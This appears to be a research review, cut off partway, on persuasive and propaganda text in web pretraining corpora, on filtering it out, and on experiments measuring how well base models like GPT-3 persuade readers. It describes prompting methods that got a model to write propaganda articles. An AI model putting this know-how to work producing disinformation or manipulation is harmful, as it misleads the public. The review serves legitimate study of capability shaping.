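# Persuasive Text in Pretraining Data and the Persuasive Skill of Base Models

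## What base models are trained on and why their persuasive skill is in question

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text, and it can write by repeatedly picking likely words. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, they turn the resulting base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The web contains a great deal of text written to get something from the reader, such as a purchase, a vote, a donation or a change of mind, and models trained on it can often write such text too. Could a model fail to learn this skill, and could a developer cause that by leaving persuasive text out of the pretraining data?

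### From a letter to a base model

Persuasive text is text that its author wrote to change what a reader believes or does. An example is a letter that a food bank sends out in November and also posts on its website. The letter opens with a fact ("Last winter we fed 412 families"), describes one of those families, a mother named Ruth with two boys, explains that $30 buys a week of groceries, and ends "Please give before Friday."

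Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, collect the letter along with recipes, court rulings, football reports, product listings and arguments about all of these. A developer removes duplicates and junk and keeps the rest as the pretraining corpus, the text the model will train on. Another program then splits the corpus into tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. "Please" is probably a single token, while "fundraising" may be split into two. A one-page letter contains a few hundred tokens, and large corpora contain trillions.

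Pretraining consists of one exercise, next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of the letter and spreads a total probability of 1 over all the tokens in its vocabulary, as a guess about which one follows. The letter itself supplies the answer. If x₁, …, x_T are the tokens of the letter, the model's error, or loss, is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the average, over the whole letter, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model has got as far as "Please give before" and gives "Friday" a probability of 0.02. The loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 it would have been about 0.7. After each batch of text an algorithm nudges the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and the exercise starts again on the next batch.

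The training loss does not measure whether a text persuaded its readers, so a fundraising letter that raised $40,000 and one that raised nothing count equally per token. Training rewards the model for learning any pattern that helps it predict the next token. In fundraising letters, a named family tends to follow the statistic, the sum requested is usually small and tied to a concrete purchase, and a deadline tends to come later. Professional copywriters know these patterns too, but experiments are needed to determine whether learning them amounts to being able to persuade.

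A base model is a language model that has had only this training, and it continues documents. Given the food bank's letterhead and "Dear neighbor," it will probably produce a letter. Given "Write me a fundraising letter," it may produce another request or a forum reply complaining about the original one, since both can follow such a sentence on the web. In post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on example answers, or on people's choices between pairs of answers, until it writes the letter on request. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) takes the view, shared by much of the field, that pretraining supplies a model's abilities more or less indiscriminately and post-training only draws them out in a usable form. That may be too simple for persuasion. In a large study by the UK's AI Security Institute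 and several universities, described in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, post-training made more difference to a model's persuasiveness than model size did.

Data filtering comes before all of this and removes text from the corpus that would teach an unwanted ability. A classifier, usually a small model, scores the text, and the developer filters out whatever scores above a threshold. Document filtering removes the food bank's whole page, including the sentence about how many families it fed. Token filtering keeps the page and drops only the flagged words from training, such as Ruth's story and the request for money. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the flagged words as context for what comes later, but their terms are left out of the sum above, so it never practices predicting them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each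 flagged token, so the model never sees the words. Loss masking keeps the page coherent, but the model may still learn something from reading the flagged words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

### Two questions

The claim that a base model unavoidably learns to persuade can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, a model trained on the web as it stands will learn to persuade because the web contains so many attempts at persuasion. On the strong reading, a model would learn to persuade from any corpus good enough to make it a competent writer, even one without fundraising letters or other persuasive text.

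The letter shows why someone might believe the strong reading. Without the appeal and the deadline, it is a clear account of a problem, a well-chosen example and some arithmetic about groceries. Journalists, teachers and novelists routinely write such things without asking for money. If persuasion is mostly a combination of these skills, a model could piece it together from text that no sensible definition would count as persuasive. One of AISI's results leans in this direction. The number of fact-checkable claims predicted persuasion in its conversations, and a corpus is full of facts from every kind of source. But AISI tested finished models, so its result shows what works on people and leaves open which pages taught the models to do it. On the other hand, a writer who had read only encyclopedias might know all about hunger but not know when to ask for the $30.

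The other question is an engineering one: whether a filter could be narrow enough to spare general writing and yet wide enough to matter. Settling the question of unavoidability does not settle this one. Even if the skill does depend on persuasive text, a filter may fail because persuasive text is hard to separate from everything else. For example, "412 families" is a plain fact, and it is in the letter because it helps persuade readers. A narrow filter that looked for donation buttons and exclamation marks would miss it, along with the newspaper column and the grant application. A filter wide enough to catch them all could also remove a good part of the web's best prose.

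Small amounts of leftover text may also affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Researchers could get basic French out of it even though its English training pages contained only occasional scraps of French.

Even if persuasive skill is unavoidable in the strong sense, filtering persuasive text out of the pretraining data might still reduce it, much as a copywriter who had never seen a fundraising letter would probably write a worse one. For some purposes, that reduction would be enough.

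### Why developers care

Rathi and Radford call the general aim capability shaping, which means reducing the abilities a developer doesn't want in a model while leaving alone the ones it does. They say a model should be able to help with good prose and biology research, but not with disinformation campaigns or bioweapons. Biology research and bioweapons differ somewhat in subject matter, and Rathi and Radford's experiment, which used medicine as its test case, relied on such a difference. But good prose and disinformation can look the same on the page, and the difference is often in who wrote the text and whether it is true.

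The reason to consider changing the pretraining data is that safeguards added later can be bypassed. A developer can train a finished model to refuse requests for propaganda, but users find prompts that get around the refusal, called jailbreaks, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove the refusal by fine-tuning. According to Rathi and Radford's reading of the literature, unlearning, which tries to erase an ability from a finished model, has so far failed to withstand even a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Companies that keep their models behind an interface can screen requests and answers with classifiers, but people have found easy ways around those too. If the base model had never acquired the ability, an attacker would at least have to teach it first.

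The extent of the danger is less clear. AISI and its partners ran three experiments with more than 76,000 participants, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. They found that conversation with a model can shift opinions under controlled conditions, and that the more persuasive models also made more inaccurate claims. But AISI sees little evidence so far of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale, and it is unsure how many people would have a long, fact-heavy political conversation with a model outside a survey. The worry is mostly about future misuse. Persuasive skill also has legitimate uses, such as helping a food bank make its case.

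Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they watch for and how they will respond, have treated persuasion inconsistently. OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and removed it in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. The subject has since returned as "harmful manipulation", partly because of regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess, according to CSET, a research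 center at Georgetown University. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets such rules, counts influence operations and election interference as harmful manipulation. It sets no risk tiers for them, describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory, and favors monitoring after release over testing before it. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which is still exploratory in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. Anthropic includes harmful manipulation in the compliance framework it wrote for regulators but not in the thresholds of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's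 *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares developers, lists two exploratory tiers for Anthropic, and for Meta only cyber, chemical and biological, and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI's position may change again, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

### Skill, inclination and opinion

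Discussions of persuasive models often confuse persuasive skill with inclination and absorbed opinions, but the two questions above concern only skill. Persuasive skill is a model's ability to write text that changes readers' attitudes or actions when someone asks for it, such as a letter that brings in money for a food bank. Inclination is the tendency to persuade when nobody asked, as when a student asks how food banks store vegetables and the answer drifts into a plea for donations. Absorbed opinions are views that a model states because they were common in its corpus, for instance that food banks do more good than cash grants. A model could repeat that opinion without convincing anyone, while a model with no discernible view on food banks could write an excellent letter for or against one.

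Google DeepMind (2026) measures a model's skill at manipulation (efficacy) separately from its inclination to manipulate (propensity). Its researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned the participants to a baseline without AI or to a model under explicit or non-explicit steering, and then recorded their attitudes and behavior.

Tests of a filter also need to separate persuasive skill from the inclination to persuade. Post-training can suppress the inclination and leave the skill intact, so a model that refuses to write propaganda may write it very well once someone gets around the refusal. A filter that happened to remove more opinion columns from one side of a dispute than from the other could shift the opinions a model expresses without changing its skill. A base model hardly has an inclination of its own, since it continues whatever document it is given. If it is given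 the top half of a sales page, it will continue the sales pitch. A researcher who counted unrequested sales pitches before and after filtering, or tallied the model's political views, could therefore find a large change without learning whether the model can persuade.

Answering the two questions takes several steps in a fairly fixed order. The first is to define persuasive text, because much depends on whether "412 families" counts. The next are to count how much persuasive text a corpus holds and to measure the skill in a base model, which does not reliably follow instructions. Researchers can then trace how much of the skill comes from pretraining, and from which kinds of text. Until that is done, there is little point in building a filter, checking whether the skill has gone and stays gone after further training, or measuring how much ordinary writing suffers. No published experiment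 appears to have removed persuasive text from a corpus, trained a model on the rest and measured how well that model persuades. There is evidence on the separate steps, though more on some than others, and most current conclusions about filtering and persuasion are inferences from it.

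## Defining persuasive text and counting it in web corpora

Defensible estimates of how much of the same corpus is persuasive range from about 2% to about 50%, depending on the definition. Researchers can classify text by genre, counting advertisements, opinion columns and speeches, or by intent, counting text written to change what a reader believes or does. They can also look for techniques such as appeals to fear, exaggeration and sale countdowns, or count only text that persuaded someone.

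*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) surveys earlier work in which researchers labeled propaganda techniques in news articles, logical fallacies in political debates, and strategies for getting people to donate. Other researchers recorded outcomes, such as whether students picked a course or whether someone's opinion changed. Most of these schemes fit one kind of text and work poorly on others, which makes it hard to use them to classify text from the whole web.

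### Five texts, four definitions

A web corpus might contain these five texts. A shop's product page advertises a headlamp ("40 hours on one charge. Only 6 left."). A newspaper editorial urges the city council to keep a branch library open. In a grant proposal, a biologist asks a foundation for $80,000 to count frogs. A county health department's leaflet explains measles and lists where children can get vaccinated. A state-media article reports on a party meeting in a neutral tone, using wording that the government sent to every paper in the country.

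| Text | Genre | Writer's intent | Technique | Effect (what someone would have to measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | Yes: advertising | Yes | Yes: scarcity, a push to buy | Sales, against a bare list of specifications |
| Editorial | Yes: opinion | Yes | Usually | Views on the library, against people who did not read it |
| Grant proposal | No: academic writing | Yes | Hardly any | Whether the foundation pays |
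| Health leaflet | No: information | Yes | Hardly any | Vaccinations, against districts without the leaflet |
| State-media article | No: news | Yes, but the text alone does not reveal it | Sometimes: stock phrases, loaded words | Trust in the party, against people who did not read it |

The definitions agree only on the product page, and even there only if it sells headlamps.

Genre is the easiest criterion to apply, because a reader can usually recognize an advertisement without knowing anything about its author. But it can miss persuasive text that doesn't look like advertising, such as the biologist's grant proposal, even though the biologist wants the $80,000 at least as badly as the shop wants the sale. The state-media article is even harder to identify by genre, because its writers deliberately made it look like news.

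Intent comes closest to what matters for training, because if a model learns persuasion from its corpus, it presumably learns from people's attempts to persuade, whatever form these take. But a definition based on intent can be too broad. Pauli and colleagues adopt a working definition from a textbook on persuasion that includes any attempt, successful or not, to influence a person's beliefs, attitudes, intentions, motivations or behavior. It lists advising and educating as near-synonyms of persuasion. Taken literally, this definition would make a school chemistry book persuasive text, and a filter based on it would remove much of the corpus.

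The obvious fix is to ask about a text's main purpose. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) does something like this in an 8,000-word rubric for labeling web pages. Its label for opinion pieces requires that the text take a stance and aim to persuade, and its label for press releases describes promotion framed as information. A separate five-step scale rates commercial bias from "none" to "pure marketing", based partly on whether a page mentions drawbacks and alternatives. The headlamp page would score near the top of that scale. The editorial, the leaflet and the state-media article would probably all score "none", because nobody is selling anything.

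Definitions by technique let an annotator point to the words that use the technique, which would suit token filtering. But Pauli and colleagues note that a list of fallacies never ends once it has to cover many domains, and that people and models both find fine-grained categories harder to detect. A more serious weakness is that these definitions can miss plain prose that persuades. Some theorists reserve "persuading" for rhetoric and use "convincing" when a writer relies on evidence and logic, and Pauli and colleagues follow them in setting convincingness aside. That is reasonable for a study of style, but it could be the wrong choice for a filter, since the number of fact-checkable claims predicted persuasion in AISI's experiments.

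Whether a text changes people's minds is the right standard for judging a model's output, but it doesn't work well for sorting training data. Nobody knows which of the billions of pages in a crawl changed anyone's mind. More importantly, the training loss doesn't depend on whether a text persuaded anyone, so a model could learn the form of persuasive writing from texts that failed to persuade.

So intent best defines persuasive text, but researchers have been able to count it only by genre. The counts below therefore use genre as a stand-in for intent. Judging by the five texts, they will miss proposals, leaflets and scripted news, and in broad genres such as blogs they will include much that was never meant to change anyone's mind.

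### How far readers agree

Any count also depends on people, or models that imitate them, labeling the same text the same way. Pauli and colleagues tested how well readers agree on persuasive language. They drew short texts from five sources: news articles with known propaganda techniques, clickbait posts on Twitter, arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, chats in which one person asks another to give to charity, and US presidential debates. Language models rewrote each text to sound either more or less persuasive. Three annotators then compared each original with its rewrite, chose the one with more persuasive language, with no ties allowed, and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, has 2,697 pairs.

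The annotators' agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement among the annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if they had handed out the same labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. At 0.61, the annotators disagreed about 39% as much as chance would produce. Pauli and colleagues call this a good level of consensus, and for a judgment this loose it is.

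This level of agreement probably makes sorting a corpus look easier than it is, though. The annotators all had degrees in the arts or humanities, and the researchers had 15.9% of the annotations redone because an annotator failed the check questions or agreed too little with the others. The pairs also came from models instructed to make the two texts differ in persuasiveness, whereas someone sorting web pages has to judge whether each page is persuasive without a less persuasive version to compare it with. On the other hand, the annotators weren't allowed to choose a tie, so they had to guess on close pairs, which would have lowered their agreement.

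Agreement also varied with the kind of text. It was highest on clickbait and the charity chats, where the persuasion is obvious. The researchers then checked whether a majority of annotators picked the version intended to be more persuasive. The majority nearly always did when the model had toned a text down. The match was weaker when a text had been rewritten to be more persuasive, and there was no match for the ChangeMyView arguments. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the forum's jargon was the cause. Another possibility is that the posts were already reasoned arguments, and that it is hard to tell from style alone whether a reasoned argument has become more persuasive. If so, a filter trained on human judgments of style would be weakest on reasoned arguments, which are common in newspapers and debate forums.

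### What one crawl contains

The most useful count comes from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*. They began with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed junk and duplicates until 200 billion tokens were left. They then gave every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, a scheme they named WebOrganizer. The topic is the page's subject and the format is the kind of page, so a vaccine leaflet and a vaccine advertisement share a topic but not a format. Llama models labeled about a million sample pages using written descriptions of the categories, and small classifiers trained on those labels categorized the rest, with some errors. The researchers instructed the Llama models to consider a page's style, purpose and origin, so the formats carry some information about intent.

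The narrowest count includes only the format for spam and advertisements, which covers keyword stuffing, short online ads and pages with no apparent purpose. This format makes up 2.2% of the tokens. Product pages add 11.5%, for a total of 13.7%, or about 27 billion tokens. That total is roughly what most people would call advertising, although the product page format also includes things like university course descriptions.

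Organizations also promote themselves on their news pages and "about us" pages. The news pages, which include press releases and company blogs, make up 3.4% of the tokens, and the "about us" pages make up 1.7%. Adding both brings the total to 18.8%. The food bank's letter would probably appear among the organizational news.

A still wider count includes individual writers who argue for a view. Nonfiction writing, where WebOrganizer puts editorials along with long reads, profiles, obituaries and memoirs, makes up 6.6% of the tokens. User reviews make up 1.9%, and personal blogs, the largest format in the corpus, make up 22.9%. Adding all three brings the total to 50.2%.

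That last total is a loose upper bound on the persuasive text in these formats, because most blogs are about things like holidays, knitting and children and aren't meant to persuade anyone. Without blogs, the total would be 27.3%. If a tenth of the blog text were persuasive, it would be 29.6%, and if half were, just under 39%. The range stays wide because Wettig and colleagues did not label which blogs were persuasive.

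The bound also leaves out persuasive text in other formats. Campaign speeches fall under audio transcripts (2.5% of tokens), and ChangeMyView arguments fall under comment sections (8.3%). The state-media article would most likely count as a news article (9.0%). The health leaflet would probably count as a knowledge article, because it is neutral in tone and comes from a reputable source, and the grant proposal would probably count as academic writing. Of the five texts, then, the 13.7% total includes only the product page, the 50.2% total adds only the editorial, and neither includes the other three.

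### The same question by register

Linguists sort texts into registers, which are kinds of text defined by their situation and purpose. Their main resource for the web is the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE). *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) describes it as nearly 50,000 texts from the open web, in eight main registers: narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, lyrical, spoken, and informational persuasion. Later versions of the scheme add a register for machine translations.

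*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many tokens a classifier assigned to each register in the English part of HPLT v2, a corpus built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Informational persuasion, meaning advertisements and commercial sites, has 421 billion tokens. Opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, has 416 billion. Spoken text, which includes interviews as well as speeches, has 32 billion. For comparison, informational description, such as wikis, has 695 billion, and narrative, such as news and blogs, has 545 billion.

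A page can carry several labels or none, so adding up the persuasive registers and dividing by the total would not give the persuasive share of the corpus. For example, a headlamp review that ends with a link to the shop might count as both opinion and informational persuasion. A subregister can also have a higher token count than the register it belongs to. Descriptions of things and people, a subregister of informational description, come to 781 billion tokens, more than informational description itself.

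*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (Burchell et al., 2025) reports how much the labels overlap in the corpus's English data. The informational persuasion label alone was on 10.8% of the data, opinion alone on 5.4% and spoken alone on 0.2%, while another 23.6% had more than one label. Commercial persuasion and opinion therefore make up at least 16.2% of the data, if none of the pages with multiple labels count, and at most 39.8%, if all of them do. That range is well within WebOrganizer's, which is mildly reassuring because the two teams defined their categories so differently.

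Commercial persuasion is twice as common as opinion in Burchell and colleagues' percentages, but the two are nearly equal in Myntti and colleagues' token counts. If the percentages count pages, the difference may arise because opinion pieces are longer than sales pages. The two teams also used different versions of the corpus, one more heavily cleaned than the other. Claims such as "a tenth of the web is advertising" need a unit, either pages or tokens, because models train on tokens.

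The mix also changes with the language. *Beyond the English Web* (2021), which applied the CORE scheme to Finnish, French and Swedish, found that informational persuasion was among the four most common registers in all three languages but relatively rare in the English corpus. Opinion was more common in English and Finnish than in French and Swedish. The paper also has a class for texts whose register the annotators could not agree on, so the annotator disagreement in Persuasive-Pairs is not limited to judgments of persuasion.

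### What quality filters already remove

Most developers run a crawl through a quality filter before training, using a classifier that keeps the pages it scores as useful. Two open filters have become standard points of comparison. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts how educational a large model would rate a page. The DCLM filter scores pages by their similarity to a reference collection that consists mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Neither was designed to select for or against persuasive text. Wettig and colleagues applied each filter to their 200 billion tokens, kept about 30 billion of the highest-scoring ones each time, and recorded how the mix of formats changed.

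| Formats in the total (percent of tokens) | Crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| … and product pages | 13.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| … and organizations' news and about pages | 18.8 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| … and nonfiction writing, user reviews and personal blogs | 50.2 | 38.7 | 43.3 |

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters each cut advertising to about a third of its former share. Sales pages teach little and read nothing like a chatbot's explanation. Nonfiction writing rises from 6.6% of tokens to 13.7% with FineWeb-Edu and 11.0% with DCLM.

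These are shares of a much smaller corpus, since filtering keeps 30 billion of 200 billion tokens, or 15% overall. Both filters keep about 5% of the ads and product pages. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 31% of the nonfiction writing and DCLM about 25%. A model trained on the filtered text would be trained on fewer editorials than one trained on the entire crawl, but they would make up a larger share of its training data.

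They may not be editorials, though. Nonfiction writing also includes essays, profiles and obituaries, and a classifier that rewards educational value might favor a long article on the history of frogs over a column about the library. Under Idahl and colleagues' rubric, for example, opinion pieces have little or no educational value unless they also teach the reader how to do something. The rise in nonfiction writing may therefore come more from essays than from argument.

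The DCLM figures are better evidence that argument survives filtering. That filter raises personal blogs from 22.9% to 26.0% of the tokens, comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4%, and audio transcripts from 2.5% to 5.1%. Pages about politics, which WebOrganizer counts as a topic, rise from 7.9% to 12.4%. FineWeb-Edu lowers the shares of blogs, comments and transcripts, and barely changes the share of politics, at 8.5%. The choice of filter therefore has a considerable effect on how much of the training data is people arguing with each other, but little effect on the amount of sales copy.

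After one of these quality filters has been applied, a persuasion filter that deleted every advertisement and product page would remove less than 5% of the remaining tokens. Most of the text that might teach persuasion would be in the blogs and nonfiction, where nobody has separated the persuasive pages from the rest.

Quality filters also miss some marketing. Idahl and colleagues took 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a large English corpus sorted by several classifiers together. Higher tiers were better written on average, but even the "high" tier contained pages with heavy commercial bias and some that were pure marketing. A single quality score can hide this because a page can be both informative and a sales pitch. For example, a page that explains in detail how to choose a headlamp, and also sells headlamps, could score well.

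Researchers can now make a larger or more recent count with *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), which contains 24 trillion tokens of English web text, 120 times as much as Wettig and colleagues labeled, and gives a document type for each of its 23.6 billion pages. The dataset also includes WebOrganizer's formats, so a researcher could repeat the nested count above with a database query. Its own scheme has a type for promotion and advertisements too, but it groups opinion columns with news reports and so cannot isolate editorials. Idahl and colleagues have published labels for more than three billion documents in several languages. When they compared German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish pages from the same pipeline, commercial bias was among the properties that differed most, so an English figure should not be carried over to a multilingual corpus.

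### The share of state propaganda

Genre labels don't reliably identify propaganda because it so often takes the form of news. Researchers have had to identify it by its source. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus assembled from several web crawls, for text matching either news articles scripted by the Chinese state or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app.

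Their companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the matching. A program cuts each document into overlapping sequences of five words and counts them, which gives a vector. It then computes the cosine similarity of the document's vector a and a state article's vector b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

and calls the document a match if the figure reaches 0.2 for any article in either collection. For two documents with 300 different sequences each, this means sharing 60 of them. Two reporters who cover the same meeting independently will not often hit on the same five words in a row 60 times, so a match nearly always means copying, whether of the entire article or of long passages.

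Of 189.5 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) overlapped with state-coordinated text. That is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and it peaked at 24% for keywords about the party's plenums, the meetings of its central committee.

As a measure of propaganda, the 1.64% omits anything the state placed outside the two collections and any propaganda that someone had rephrased, but it would include a critic's blog that quoted a speech at length. CulturaX is also not the corpus of any commercial model, and companies do not disclose theirs, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models indirectly. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, and the models completed them 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed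 ordinary web phrases. The models had probably been trained on the material, but the completion rates do not show how much of it. The experiments that followed were about the opinions a model absorbs from such text, not whether it learns to persuade.

Russian propaganda in English is far scarcer, at least from the one network that has been counted. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that has used AI to publish millions of articles. The archive held 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl has collected more than 250 billion pages, so that is fewer than one in six million. DFRLab expects even this small share to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russia. That might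 happen on topics where little else exists, but the count alone does not show that it will.

A page in the archive may also never reach a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. It had also saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, but the same test recovered none of them. Common Crawl archived empty pages from many sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that republish state media, because those sites load their articles with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run.

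## Measuring persuasive skill in a base model

Llama 3.1 405B Base could continue RT's article about biological laboratories because it had more or less memorized the text, so the continuation does not show whether the model could write a persuasive article of its own. Testing that requires getting the model to write a new article arguing a chosen side of a chosen subject, then seeing whether it changes readers' minds. Getting a base model to write such an article is already difficult.

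If a researcher asks for an editorial in defense of the branch library, the model may answer with another request, as it might with the fundraising letter. That won't change any reader's view of the library, so the researcher will measure an effect of about zero. The same model might have produced a decent editorial if the researcher had typed a headline and a byline instead.

Filtering editorials and sales pages out of the pretraining data could make a model worse at recognizing when a prompt calls for persuasive text, even if it could still write it. A lower score after filtering might therefore mean that the model had lost the skill, or only that it had missed the cue.

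### Getting a base model to do the task

One workaround is an example-based, or few-shot, prompt, in which the researcher pastes in a few finished texts of the desired kind and then starts another. Because a base model continues documents, the most likely continuation is one more text of the same kind. In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, the line "Persuade someone to receive a coronavirus vaccine:" along with two sample messages. One output was usable, urging the reader to get the vaccine soon and mentioning travel, work and visits to family. But another output from the same prompt advised the reader to take the information from the vaccine insert to a health care provider "to help this process go smoothly." Outputs from one prompt can differ this much, so a single output is not a reliable measure of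 the model's persuasive skill.

The other workaround is to give every model in the comparison the same light fine-tuning. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 22 base models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They used 10,000 examples from GPT-4 Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and first deleted refusals and phrases such as "As an AI language model". They did not train the models for persuasion. Three passes through the examples, at 16 per update, took 1,875 updates, which is tiny next to pretraining. Since every model got the same fine-tuning, any remaining differences should have come mostly from size and pretraining.

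Both workarounds, though, can expose a filtered model to the kind of text that the filter removed. The sample messages in a few-shot prompt are persuasive text, so the model could copy persuasive patterns from them. A fine-tuning set of general requests probably includes a few slogans and sales letters too. To test a filter carefully, researchers would remove these from the fine-tuning set. They could also use few-shot prompts whose examples pair a request with some other kind of answer, such as a recipe or a summary. The experiments below did not need these precautions, because none of them compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

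### The early experiments with GPT-3

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) give the clearest early evidence that a base model can persuade. They started with six articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert and probably state-aligned campaigns from Russia or Iran. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, they built a prompt from three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, which supplied the style, and one or two sentences from the original article, which supplied the point. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded outputs only for being too long or too short.

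In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each respondent said how far they agreed with the main claims of four of the six articles, chosen at random, without first reading an article. These answers served as the control. The respondent then read an article on each of the other two topics, either the original or one written by GPT-3, and said how far they agreed with its claim.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
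|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts, best of three per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3 raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real propaganda. Two of its 18 articles did not contain the intended claim, and leaving them out narrows the 3.9-point gap by 2.1 points. More than half of the gap therefore came from GPT-3 failing to do the task. With edited prompts, in which the researchers improved the English of the sample articles and stated the claim in their own words, the remaining gap was one point, which could easily be chance.

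The 52.7% is less impressive than it looks because the "best" article was the one that did best in the survey itself. The highest of three noisy results is partly luck, and each original article had only one result.

The size of all these effects is also partly due to the topics. Few Americans had firm views on who was paying for sanctions or walls, so a single article could supply most of what a reader knew. The prompt also gave GPT-3 its claim and three examples of style, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-3 could choose a claim itself. It shows that GPT-3 could write a convincing article around a given claim, which is a large part of a propagandist's job.

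It also matters which GPT-3 a study used, because OpenAI offered several models under that name and some had been through post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists "davinci" among the base GPT-3 models and "davinci-instruct-beta" and the "text-davinci" series separately. Goldstein and colleagues used davinci, so their result is about a base model. In January 2024, OpenAI replaced davinci with davinci-002, another base model, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the experiment on the original through OpenAI's service.

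Other GPT-3 experiments are weaker evidence about base models. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which follow instructions, for a persuasive message of 200 or 250 words. The messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points, and for four other policies by 3.2 points on average. Messages by laypeople competing for a $100 bonus did about as well on the two bans, the only policies for which the researchers compared them. Karinshak and colleagues tried plain requests, few-shot prompts and davinci-instruct-beta. In CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages, but people had picked those messages from GPT-3's output,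 and CSET's summary doesn't specify the version.

### Model size and task completion

Goldstein and colleagues tested only one model, so they could not say what made it persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 models of different sizes. Of these, 22 were base models from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon), with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The other two were commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, used as released. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of 10 positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, for a total of 720 messages.

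In April and May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 25,982 US adults to one issue each. About three quarters read one message by a model, 5% read one by a person, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 points toward its position. Larger models did better, by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. On this estimate, a model with N₂ parameters has an advantage over a model with N₁ parameters of

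1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

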